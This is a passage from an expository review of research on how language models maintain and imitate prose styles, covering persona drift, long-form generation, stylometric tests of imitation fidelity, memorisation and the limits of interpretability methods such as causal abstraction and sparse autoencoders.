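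*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured distance in events instead of tokens. Four tuned models with 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story". Another model divided the stories into 23,355 events and labelled each by whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. Probes on the writing model's activations predicted these labels better than base rates for at least four events ahead. For the next event, they also beat predictors that used only the text so far. They did not for later events, so their predictions there may reflect only what the existing story makes likely.

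In a further test on OLMo-3.1-32B, Jung and colleagues steered along the direction that predicted a change in a relationship. At one steering strength, the share of such events rose by 17 percentage points, and fell by 24 when they reversed the direction. The same procedure failed in Gemma. Steering throughout a story also can't show that the model normally uses this direction to prepare for the next event.

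Other studies find information about the whole response before it begins. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) predicts the length of a response and the choice of characters in a story from activations on the prompt, and *LARFT* (2026) uses a probe at the first generated token to look for a planned length. Hanna and Ameisen object that prediction alone doesn't establish planning. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of its future tokens even though the model doesn't need a plan to count.

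For the third paragraph of the train story, these results make it plausible that the model is roughly predicting the evening train by the end of verse 11. They give little reason to think that the words of verse 14 or the moral at the end are already determined by then.

### Drift and fading attention

Researchers have mainly measured how personas drift in conversations. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that when Kenneth Li and colleagues had LLaMA-2-70B talk to itself in 2024, it departed significantly from its instructions within eight rounds. Li's team suggested that attention to the system prompt decays as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites later work that found the same decline in compliance across several model architectures.

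The arithmetic of attention makes the explanation plausible. The weights that a head gives to earlier tokens add up to 1, so new tokens compete with the request. If the request has m tokens, each scoring s higher than the n tokens that follow it, then

share of attention on the request = meˢ / (meˢ + n)

With m = 10 and s = 4, the share falls as follows:

| Later tokens | Attention on the request |
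| --- | --- |
| 100 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 35% |
| 10,000 | 5% |

The decline isn't inevitable, because a head could keep the share constant by raising s by about 2.3 for every tenfold increase in length. Drift within a single response may well be slower than these experiments suggest, too. In a conversation, some of the attention goes to a user's modern English, whereas in the train story it goes to more biblical prose, which supports the same style.

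The result also depends on how one measures drift. *SPASM* (2026) asks a model the same questions about its persona's concerns, emotions and motivations before and during a conversation, and compares the answers:

driftₜ = 1 − cos(e(rₜ), e(r₀))

Here r₀ is the first answer, rₜ is the answer at time t, and e turns an answer into an embedding. This measure is designed to compare meaning rather than wording, so it could miss a change from "cometh" to "comes". For the train story, it would be more useful to count archaic and modern forms in each paragraph and check sentence rhythm.

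*ContextEcho* (2026) comes closer to style because it includes register. It tested 23 frontier models from 10 organisations in long programming sessions. Some models drifted substantially and others much less, and neither model family nor the amount of reasoning predicted which. Compacting the context, which replaces a long history with a shorter one, did not reliably restore the original register. Restating the instruction did, as did adding a short anchor text that re-established the assistant's manner. But the anchor helped models follow unrelated format rules no more than a placebo text with the same structure did, so it seems to reset the register without improving instruction-following in general.

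In these sessions, the original register was the assistant's own. A literary request has the opposite problem, because the model has to stay away from its default. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* cites a 2024 study in which models forgot users' constraints over many turns and went back to their default patterns. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks activations in three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, along a direction that separates the default assistant from other roles. Conversations about philosophy and therapy often moved away from the assistant, while some writing conversations started further from it and then moved back. If the model moved back in this way during the train story, the story might use "unto" less and contain more tidy explanation, but the study did not test whether this movement changes the prose.

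### Training for long outputs

To keep up a style over a long passage, a model must be able to write that much text. In tests with four target lengths, *LongWeave* (2025) found that most models missed the requested length, and missed by more at targets of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Qwen-long averaged only 1,734 tokens at the 8,000-token target. A likely reason is that tuning data contain mostly short responses.

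Methods designed for length help models write longer text. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) compares its method with LongWriter-8B, an earlier model built for long outputs, on a task with 100 sections. The new method averaged 15,651 words, LongWriter averaged 6,320, and other models produced fewer than 1,000. The new method's output length also varied less from run to run, by 14% compared with 45% for LongWriter. However, *LongWeave* found no direct link between output length and task performance.

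Books offer long examples in a consistent human style, but few books come with a request that would have produced them. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, a study from the company Pageshift Entertainment, constructs the missing steps by working backwards from about 6,000 public-domain books:

1. A language model divides each chapter into scenes, summarises them and scores them for qualities such as action, dialogue and pace.
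2. It combines these into chapter summaries, then into a plan of the whole book with its characters, story arcs and rules of the fictional world. It also writes a profile of about 35 points describing the book's style, including tense, diction, syntax and punctuation.
3. From all this it writes a request that a user might have made.
4. Training reverses the order. The new model learns to go from the request to the plans, and from the plans to the original human text.

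Examples average about 107,000 tokens. Across the collection, plans make up 39% of the tokens and requests 0.2%. The researchers started from a 14-billion-parameter base model because they thought an assistant's habits of explaining and resolving everything would get in the way of fiction.

The test used the first chapters from 360 new requests. A language model extracted details such as goals and open questions from each chapter, and fixed rules then determined whether the chapter passed. The table compares the pass rates with those of two leading assistants of the time and the best of three open models.

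| Test | Book model | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Best open model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The setup becomes a live problem | 34.4% | 18.9% | 22.8% | 43.7% |
| The same goal stays active | 31.4% | 18.6% | 37.8% | 44.0% |
| A blocked goal triggers a response | 74.0% | 25.3% | 51.4% | 63.8% |
| A mystery remains unresolved | 32.3% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 15.9% |
| The initial situation is clear | 80.3% | 78.6% | 86.9% | 94.2% |
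| The viewpoint stays under control | 88.5% | 86.9% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| Exposition meets a local need | 15.8% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 14.2% |

The book model beat both assistants on four tests and all five rivals on three. It was most clearly better at leaving questions open and making characters respond to obstacles. None of the tests measured whether the prose kept to a style, and they covered only the opening chapter.

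Chapters followed their plans less closely as the book went on. The first chapter scored 73.1% for following its plan, the second 65.4% and the last one evaluated 50.8%. The model writes the first chapter's plan directly from the book plan and the other chapter plans afterwards, which partly explains the first drop but not the later decline. Details also disappeared between stages. For original fiction, the initial preview of the book scored 93.7% for following the request, but the book plan scored only 54.2% for following the preview.

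### What the book model attends to

The model kept attending strongly to the plans even in later chapters, so the study's measurements don't clearly support fading attention as the explanation for the decline. While the model wrote a chapter, typically about half of its attention went to earlier parts of the context, such as the plans, and half to the chapter itself. Early and late layers attended more to the earlier material, and middle layers more to the current chapter. In one example, attention to the section on the world's rules rose sharply when the story discussed alliances between factions.

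A model can keep attending to a plan and still fail to follow it. Attention weights show where heads copy information from, but not which information they copy or whether later layers use it. Averaging attention across heads could also hide a few important ones that stopped attending to the plan.

The researchers also trained a sparse autoencoder on the book model and searched it for features tied to recurring kinds of writing. A language model proposed labels from 3,600 generated samples. The researchers merged the labels into 1,632, and the language model marked where each one applied. Features active in those places became candidates. The researchers then tested how much each feature favoured a fitting next word over a contrasting one, such as "conflict" over "peace", and kept six writing behaviours.

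| Behaviour | Test passages | Average support | Passages in support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes conflict | 24 | 0.847 | 79% |
| Immediate threat | 24 | 0.527 | 83% |
| Search for a hidden truth | 32 | 0.142 | 62% |
| Survival at a cost | 64 | 0.138 | 61% |
| Secret or uncanny discovery | 32 | 0.018 | 44% |
| General explanatory paragraph | 216 | 0.016 | 53% |

Support is the change in the log odds of the fitting word, so the conflict feature multiplied that word's odds by about 2.3 on average. The last two behaviours had almost no average effect. Most of the six describe what happens in a story, and none corresponds to an author or a period style. They may help explain why generated books keep returning to danger and difficult choices, but not how a book keeps its voice.

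The study also shows feedback at its worst. Although the researchers trained the model on sequences of up to 262,144 tokens, sufficiently long outputs eventually fell into repetition and never recovered. Strong steering can cause a similar collapse, but here nobody was pushing on the activations. Suppose the chance of leaving a loop is 50% after the first repetition and halves with each further one. The chance of never leaving is then

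(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) … ≈ 29%

If the chance of leaving a loop stayed at even 1% per step, the loop would eventually end. It can become permanent only if repetition keeps making further repetition more likely.

### Consistent style and coherent plot

Style and plot can fail separately. Suppose verse 12 had read, "And at noon the train came, and the man rejoiced with great joy." This keeps the style but contradicts verse 5, where the porter said that no train would leave before evening. "The evening train finally pulled in, and he hurried to his seat" fits the plot but loses the style. An essay in the manner of Samuel Johnson could likewise keep its balanced clauses but reach a conclusion that contradicts its premises.

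The measurements fit this distinction, though no single study tracks both over a long literary text. In *ContextEcho*, drift mostly affected behaviour that depended on identity or register, so a model's manner can change more than the rest of its work. The book study found that the text departed from the planned events, but did not check whether it also departed from the 35 points of style.

Style is easier to keep up than the details of the story because almost any stretch of the text contains it. Sarfati and colleagues' probes could usually identify a novel from at most 128 tokens, and the last few verses of the train story contain many examples of "and", "unto" and old verb endings. A head that attends to any of them gets useful information about the style. The time of the next train appears only in verse 5, so a head has to find that particular verse. A model can therefore contradict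 the porter's answer and still write "cometh" for pages afterwards.

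## How faithful the imitation is

A story can keep to one style throughout and still imitate the King James Bible poorly. Tests of imitation give results that at first seem to conflict, and an account of how models write in a style has to explain them all. Readers often recognise the style at once, and in one large experiment they came to prefer a model's imitations to those of trained writers. But programs that identify authors by their habits of wording reject most imitations. Models also imitate some writers much better than others, and training a model further on an author's books can reverse expert readers' opinion of the result.

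### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is unusually easy to check with Bible translations, because each verse already exists in the target style. Carlson and colleagues had two early systems rewrite verses from one version in the style of another, then compared the output with the real verses. When the target was the American Standard Version, both systems correctly changed "Lord" to "Jehovah" and used the old verb "seemeth". The story about the missed train has no seventeenth-century version to compare with, so it needs a test that works without a reference text.

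Burrows's Delta, a measure from 2002, compares how often two texts use very common words such as "the", "and" and "of". According to *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026), writers choose these words subconsciously, the topic has little effect on them, and they are hard to control consistently. Each word's frequency becomes a z-score, which is its distance from the average of a set of comparison texts, in units of the usual spread. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) gives the formula as

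Δ = (1/m) Σᵢ |zᵢ(Q) − zᵢ(A)|

where Q is the disputed text, A is a candidate author's writing, and m is the number of words compared. The candidate with the lowest Delta is the most likely author.

Suppose a model starts the train story like this:

> Lo, the weary traveller, clutching a crust of bread, hasteneth unto the platform, yet the iron chariot hath departed.

Many readers would accept this as biblical because of "lo", "hasteneth", "unto" and "hath". But the sentence contains no "and", and "clutching a crust of bread" is the kind of participial clause that GPT-4o overuses. Over a whole story in this manner, the counts per 1,000 words might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

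| Word | Average of comparison texts | Usual spread | King James | Imitation | Modern novel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| and | 30 | 10 | 65 | 35 | 28 |
| the | 60 | 10 | 80 | 60 | 58 |
| a | 22 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 24 |

The z-scores of the imitation differ from those of the King James by 3, 2 and 3, so Delta is 8/3, or about 2.7. They differ from those of the modern novel by 0.7, 0.2 and 0.5, so Delta is about 0.5, and by this test the story is modern prose. A real test would use a hundred words or more. A few of them, such as "unto", would bring the imitation closer to the King James, but most would not.

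Other programs learn which features to compare. Authorship attribution programs pick the most likely author from a list, and authorship verification programs decide whether two texts share an author. Several recent studies use LUAR, a network trained on Reddit posts to give similar vectors to texts by the same person. Such a network can detect more than word counts, but nobody can tell from the vectors which features it used, and subject matter may be among them.

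Human readers can judge the effect of a passage as a whole, but they are expensive and often disagree. Language models are cheaper judges, but *PersonalBench* (Sawant, 2026) found that they can score an imitation higher than the author's own writing. Qwen 3 32B wrote 1,000 posts, using several methods to imitate 50 bloggers. A second model listed five traits of each blogger's style and checked the posts for them. When Qwen worked from a written profile of the blogger's style, the second model found 54% of the traits in its posts, compared with 43% in the bloggers' own posts.

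LUAR gave the opposite result. The similarity between these imitations and the target blogger's posts was 0.50, compared with 0.63 for two random bloggers and 0.76 for two sets of posts by the same blogger. Across all 1,000 texts, the judge's scores and LUAR's were almost uncorrelated (0.01). According to Sawant, the profile and the checklist both consist of whatever features of a style a language model identifies, so a text that follows the profile will do well on the checklist. Such a judge could easily score an exaggerated imitation above the author's own writing.

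A classifier can have a similar weakness. In *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), models imitated three French authors, including Louis-Ferdinand Céline, who is known for his spoken style. Of the Céline imitations, a style classifier most often accepted those by Mistral and Gemini, which emphasised surface markers, even though GPT's were closer to the pattern that defines his writing.

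### Ordinary writers

Private individuals are a hard test because a model was probably trained on little or none of their writing. In *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025), Wang, Tripto and colleagues tested how well six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, could imitate about 400 journalists, office workers, forum users and bloggers. Each model wrote more than 40,000 texts. For each text, it received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of something else that person had written, and had to turn the summary into a full text in the person's style. Four of the models also did the task with only the summary.

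The table shows how often a verification program judged that the imitation and the original text had the same author.

| Kind of writing | With five samples | With the summary only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Email | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

The high scores for news are weak evidence of imitation, since models did almost as well without seeing any of the journalist's writing. Journalists tend to cover particular subjects, and the summary reveals the subject. The verification program was also right about only 89% of pairs of real news texts, so a pass rate of 97% suggests that the test was easy to pass. Writing samples made a clearer difference in emails and blogs.

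Increasing the number of samples from two to ten changed the scores very little. Choosing samples on the same subject as the target text lowered the pass rate from 95% to 81% for emails and from 19% to 10% for blogs. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on one subject show less of the writer's range.

In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) removed the advantage of a familiar subject by having GPT-4o rewrite one person's text in the style of many others, so the content was the same for every target. They then applied six verification methods to the imitations. For three of the methods, they first replaced most content words with grammatical labels. The methods rejected most of the imitations, whether of emails, text messages or tweets. Elaborate prompts, including one that made the model draft several plans and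 vote on them, did no better overall than a single-sentence request.

LUAR and another network, STAR, rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. Zeng and Nini think this is partly because GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it was imitating. People repeat their favourite words and phrases, and that repetition is part of their style.

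Models newer than GPT-4o (2024) have not done much better. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six models available in January 2026. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with very consistent styles, gave each model three reviews by one of them, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. An imitation passed if its LUAR distance from the samples was below 0.265, the value that best separated pairs of texts by the same author from pairs by different authors.

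Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never passed. No published test of imitation appears to cover models released in the second half of 2026.

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With a simple prompt, it reproduced 743 sentences from the samples word for word, and it still reproduced 690 when the prompt strongly forbade copying. The 100 reviewers together repeated only 58 sentences between two sets of their own reviews. Gemini also adapted sentences to the new product, for example by changing "fitbit" to "the developers" in a complaint about a missing feature. Most of the other models instead reused fewer of a reviewer's phrases than the reviewer did.

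### Famous authors

For a famous author, the model can draw on its training as well as the prompt. One researcher had the May 2024 version of GPT-4o write 45 short stories on themes shared by Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea* and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. Some prompts didn't specify a style, some named one of the two authors, and some included a 15,000-word excerpt. In the table, variety is the number of different words per 100, measured over stretches of 1,000 words.

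| Text | Words per sentence | Variety of vocabulary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, no style requested | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| Hemingway, by name | 13.5 | 47.8 |
| Hemingway, with excerpt | 13.0 | 42.7 |
| *The Old Man and the Sea* | 14.2 | 34.6 |
| Shelley, by name | 17.7 | 45.6 |
| Shelley, with excerpt | 19.8 | 38.6 |
| *Frankenstein* | 41.5 | 44.3 |

GPT-4o's imitations of Hemingway had short sentences, the feature of his prose that most people know. But Hemingway also repeats plain words, and naming him made GPT-4o's vocabulary more varied than usual. The excerpt only slightly reduced this effect. When GPT-4o imitated Shelley, its sentences grew longer but remained less than half the length of hers. A comparison of the 1,000 most common words separated both novels from all the imitations. The experiment used only one book by each author, so some of these differences may reflect that book rather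 than the author's style in general.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which readers judged imitations of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes competed against three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Writers and models received the same instructions: 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed outline of a real passage to write in up to 450 words.

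For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They trained each copy to generate the original excerpt from the author's name and the description. They kept the test passages out of the training data.

The same 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees judged the results, though no writer judged their own work. Another paper on the experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), reports 131 general readers, or 159 readers in all, and the same reversal among experts. The table shows how often each group chose the AI text over the human one in the version with 516 general readers.

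| AI text | Readers | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted | Experts | 29% | 26% |
| Prompted | General | 51% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned | Experts | 74% | 58% |
| Fine-tuned | General | 80% | 70% |

The study's headline figures are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. An odds ratio of 8.16 for the experts' judgement of style sounds like a preference of eight to one. But it divides the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human text, so it is the square of the ordinary odds:

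p / (1 − p) = √8.16 = 2.86, so p = 74%

The percentages for fine-tuned text are the study's own estimates, and those for prompted text follow from its odds ratios in the same way.

These readers compared two imitations, so the result does not mean that the fine-tuned text could pass as the author's own, and it covers only short passages written from a detailed outline. Experts agreed with one another fairly well about style, while general readers judging the prompted texts agreed only slightly more than they would by chance. The fine-tuned text beat the human writers' on style for 29 of the 30 authors, and imitations were no better for authors with more books.

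A drawback of training on an author's books is that the model learns their subjects along with their style. A method called EDITORS, from Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, tries to separate the two. A language model first rewrites the author's passages as plain statements of what happens. The researchers train a small add-on on these statements and find the directions in the activations, V, that it uses most. These directions should mainly carry content. A second add-on then learns from the real passages with those directions removed:

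x′ = x − VVᵀx

In the earlier example with two numbers, one for archaic wording and one for pastoral subjects, V would be (0, 1). A King James passage at (5, 4) would become (5, 0), and the second add-on could learn "unto" from it but not its references to sheep. The researchers report that their method matches styles more closely and copies less than competing methods. They limit how many directions they remove because style and content are only partly separate inside the model, and removing too many would lose information the task needs.

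### Why prompted imitations fall short

Requests that specify too little explain some of the gap, since a few samples usually work better than none, but they don't seem to be the main cause. If they were, ten samples should work much better than two, and detailed instructions should beat a single sentence. In the experiment with 50 authors, experts preferred the human imitations even though the models had 20 excerpts and an expert description of the style.

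Another possibility is that the model has too little information about the style. This is likely for private writers, because the samples are its only source. It is less convincing for famous writers, since recent models recognise their work well. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, showed models new stories without their authors' names. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of the stories by authors it rated very familiar, 20% of those by authors it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by authors it rated unfamiliar.

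The stories came out after the model did, so it could not have memorised them. But it may have relied partly on an author's usual subjects. Recognising a style is also easier than producing it, so the model may not be able to imitate a style it can recognise.

The remaining explanation, that the default register gets in the way, has the most direct support for the models in these tests. In Sawant's experiment, imitations of two different bloggers had a similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for two real bloggers. LUAR could still match imitations of the same blogger quite well, so the samples did change the writing, but only within a narrow range around Qwen's own style. Similarly, when three models rewrote personal stories in *Voice Under Revision* (2026), all three moved the stories towards the same general style. Function words and vocabulary changed most.

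Fine-tuning seems to remove much of this interference. In the experiment with 50 authors, an AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts disliked texts that the detector rated as clearly artificial, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it. But training on an author's books also teaches the model about that author, so these results don't separate the two explanations. Fine-tuning a model on Atwood and then asking it to imitate Rushdie would help separate them. If the Rushdie imitation also improved, the model's original default style would have been a large part of the problem.

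### Famous and private styles

A name can be enough when the model knows the style well, as with the King James Bible, but to imitate the user's aunt it needs a sample of her letters. The recognition results suggest that a name quickly becomes less useful as familiarity falls, since Opus 5.5 did far worse with moderately familiar authors than with those it knew well.

Famous styles also tend to have features that readers notice quickly. A few uses of "thou" and "cometh" are enough to suggest the Bible, and the many existing parodies give a model more examples of the features people expect. A blogger's style may lie mostly in punctuation, favourite phrases and the frequency of common words. An imitation without these can still sound like a blog, but not like that person's blog.

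Gupta and Ishihara found that, for five of the six models, the more a reviewer's samples resembled one another, the closer the imitations came. They found no reliable link between how different a reviewer was from the others and how well models imitated that reviewer, so being unusual isn't enough by itself to make a style easy to imitate. This may not hold for the King James Bible, which differs from modern prose much more than one product review differs from another.

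### Recited or composed

Copies of the King James Bible are all over the web, so a model can produce good biblical prose by reproducing memorised passages. GPT-3 once reproduced the opening sentence of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* in this way. The usual test for such copying is to look for long runs of words that the output shares with the source.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, ran this test on 81 copyrighted books. They gave GPT-4o summaries of passages and asked it 100 times to write each passage in its author's style. Shared runs of at least five words covered only about 7% of a book on average, even after pooling all the attempts, and the longest run was 26 words. The model therefore composed most of this output rather than copying it. But the researchers found that fine-tuning on books can make the model reproduce verbatim text that it normally does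 not, so low overlap doesn't show that the model no longer stores the original.

In the experiment with 50 authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues found no verbatim copying from the training books in the fine-tuned texts. Overlap with the authors' real passages was also low, at 0.16 to 0.23 on ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for words that two texts share in the same order. The books were modern and under copyright, and companies try to stop their models from reproducing such books. Companies have no copyright reason to suppress the King James Bible, so a model may quote it more freely.

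Tools such as Infini-gram can search an entire training collection for an exact string of words. Desai and colleagues point out that nobody outside the companies that make the leading models can use these tools on them, because their training text is not public. Searching the web instead can miss quotations. When Liu and colleagues looked for recited passages in more than 8 trillion tokens of web text, about 61% had no exact match, although nearly all the books they came from were in large collections of pirated copies.

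For biblical prose, a search is much simpler because the likely source is a single public book. No published study appears to have run one on a modern chatbot's biblical stories, but one verse of the train story shows what to expect: "the porter lifted up his voice, and said, Behold, the train cometh." The King James Bible contains "lifted up his voice" and "and said, Behold" many times, and any good imitation would reuse such phrases, but the full sentence isn't in it. The model would be copying phrases of three or four words and composing the sentence that joins them.

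## Limits of the methods used to explain the process

A text search can show which phrases in the train story come from the King James Bible, but not how the network composed the rest. A full explanation would have to predict which words a style request changes. In verse 14, for example, "its doors" becomes "the doors thereof", while "train" stays the same. The explanation would also have to identify the heads, neurons or directions responsible, and disabling them would have to remove the old verb endings while leaving the evening train in the story. It would also have to hold for styles and larger models that were not used to develop it. Sharkey and colleagues include predicting behaviour in new situations among the aims of the field.

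No existing account explains the whole process. Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts when a persona takes over, but it doesn't identify the components involved. Izawa and colleagues identified attention heads and intervened on them, but their result doesn't predict any particular word. More experiments would close some of these gaps, but others come from the methods themselves.

### Many algorithms for one network

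Causal abstraction is a common way to test an explanation. Researchers propose a simple algorithm with named variables, such as "style", and look for a mapping from the network's activations to those variables. They then run the model on two prompts, take the part of the activation that supposedly holds one variable in the first run, copy it into the second, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

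Suppose a very small network has to choose the verb after "Behold, the train" or "Behold, the trains", and its activation is a single number:

| Request | Subject | Activation | Verb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biblical | train | 1 | cometh |
| Plain | train | 2 | comes |
| Biblical | trains | 3 | come |
| Plain | trains | 4 | come |

Algorithm A stores two variables, the style and whether the subject is plural. Algorithm B also stores whether the subject is plural, but its other variable, m, is 1 for a biblical request with one train or a plain request with several, and 0 otherwise. B doesn't store the style, but can compute it from these two variables.

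To test A, we copy "biblical" from the third row into the second. A predicts "cometh", because the request now counts as biblical and there is one train. A's mapping assigns activation 1 to that combination, so the copy changes the activation from 2 to 1, and the network produces "cometh". To test B, we copy m = 1 from the fourth row into the second. B also predicts "cometh", and its mapping also changes the activation from 2 to 1. Every other swap works for both algorithms too, so both get a perfect score, although the network stores the style according to only one of them.

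*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that an unrestricted mapping can fit any algorithm to any network if different inputs always produce different activations and some activation can produce each possible output. It also reports mappings that scored 100% on language models with random weights, in a task that involved working out who receives something in a sentence with two names. An untrained model can't do this task, so the mapping must have supplied the algorithm.

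The usual reply is to allow only simple mappings. Suppose the toy network's activation is two numbers instead of one, (1, 0) for a biblical request with one train and (0, 1) for a plain request with several. A linear mapping can read the style from the first number, but it can't produce m, because no weighted sum of the two numbers is high for (1, 0) and (0, 1) but low for (0, 0) and (1, 1). This rules out Algorithm B. Testing on new cases also helps. A mapping fitted to "come" will probably fail on "go" and "speak" if it only memorised labels. Sutter and colleagues' own results give some support for preferring simple mappings, since the mapping needed for a perfect score became less complex as a model trained.

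But a network may not store its variables in a linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a variable in a pretrained language model that definitely takes a non-linear form, while Sutter and colleagues think the evidence increasingly points to non-linear concepts. If they are right, a linear test could miss a real representation of style, and a more flexible test could seem to find one that doesn't exist. They see no principled way to choose how flexible the mapping should be.

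*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear mappings can also sometimes join causally unrelated features into a combination that behaves like the variable researchers were looking for. With a more flexible mapping, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether its verb was singular or plural. For biblical prose, a mapping might combine verse numbers with a solemn tone and pass every test on texts that have both. A comic story in King James English without verse numbers would be a better test.

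### Testing one component at a time

Many of the experiments on instructions and styles change one head or layer, measure the effect, and move on to the next. This works well if the effects add up. To check whether they do, let f be the improvement from restoring a component in a damaged run:

interaction = f(A and B) − f(A) − f(B)

Suppose heads A and B can each copy "-eth" from earlier verses, and either is enough to produce "cometh". Restoring one gives an improvement of 1, and restoring both also gives 1, so the interaction is −1. If researchers instead remove one head at a time from a normal run, nothing changes, so both heads look irrelevant. If "cometh" needs both heads, as with the layers that Bigoulaeva and colleagues had to copy together, restoring either one alone gives 0 and restoring both gives 1, so the interaction is +1.

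The computation needed to test combinations of heads grows quickly. GPT-J's 448 heads form 100,128 pairs and almost 15 million groups of three. Researchers can remove a whole group at once, as Izawa and colleagues did, but then they don't know which heads in the group mattered.

Tests that remove one source of information at a time work poorly for literary style because much of the evidence for the style is redundant. At verse 12, an attention head could get the style from the request, a summary of it or any of the eleven earlier verses. Removing one of these sources may change nothing, even if the model normally uses it.

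### Do dictionaries find the model's own features?

A sparse autoencoder's features depend partly on chance. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. With a dictionary of 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared in both runs, though some autoencoder designs were more stable than others. Paulo and Belrose concluded that such a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses. A feature for "archaic verbs and pronouns" could therefore be a single unit in one dictionary and two or three in another, with no change to the model.

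AxBench, the benchmark behind Wu and colleagues' comparison of steering with prompting, tested whether such features are useful in practice. It took concepts from feature labels and had each method bring them into responses from two Gemma-2 models. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

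score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero for any quality makes the overall score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for text that just repeats a word such as "unto". Fine-tuning came closest to prompting. Sparse autoencoders did poorly, and the simple difference in means also beat them at detecting concepts.

Later the same year, Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov replied that researchers had been steering with the wrong features. Some features mainly detect a concept in the input, while others mainly affect the output. Choosing only features with a clear effect on the output made steering two to three times as good, which brought it close to methods that train on labelled examples. Features can therefore be useful for steering, but a label based on the texts that activate a feature doesn't show whether it has a clear effect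 on the output.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the weights to find which tokens each feature promotes and checked whether those tokens belong together, like "freezing", "frozen" and "chilled". In two Gemma-2 models, only about a quarter of features passed. Liu and Deng then removed 100 passing features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The median change in the score of a feature's top token was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for similar features that had failed. So some features affect words as their weights predict. Many of the others may have effects that no list of words describes, such as changing where the next layer's heads attend. A feature that kept the heads' attention on the request could matter a great deal for style without promoting any archaic words.

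Dictionaries may turn out to be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that a model's own neurons are readable with better tools. Preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function. Reading neurons directly would remove the doubt caused by differences between autoencoder seeds. However, Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on how broadly one defines a function. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that even if researchers understand some of what a neuron does, it is hard to guarantee that they understand all of it, because its role may change when it combines with other neurons.

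### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is meant to show a whole chain of causes. Researchers first train a replacement model, which imitates the original using more readable features. Then, for one prompt and one output token, they trace which features contributed to one another and to that token. Lindsey and colleagues used this method in their study of rhyme planning.

Their simplest example is a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph led from Dallas through a "Texas" feature to "Austin". When the researchers swapped the Texas feature for a California one in the original model, it answered "Sacramento". This test on the original model is essential because the graph describes the replacement model. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs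 in every test, so good imitation doesn't prove that the replacement model works like the original. Intervening on the original reduces this problem, but the features still come from the replacement model.

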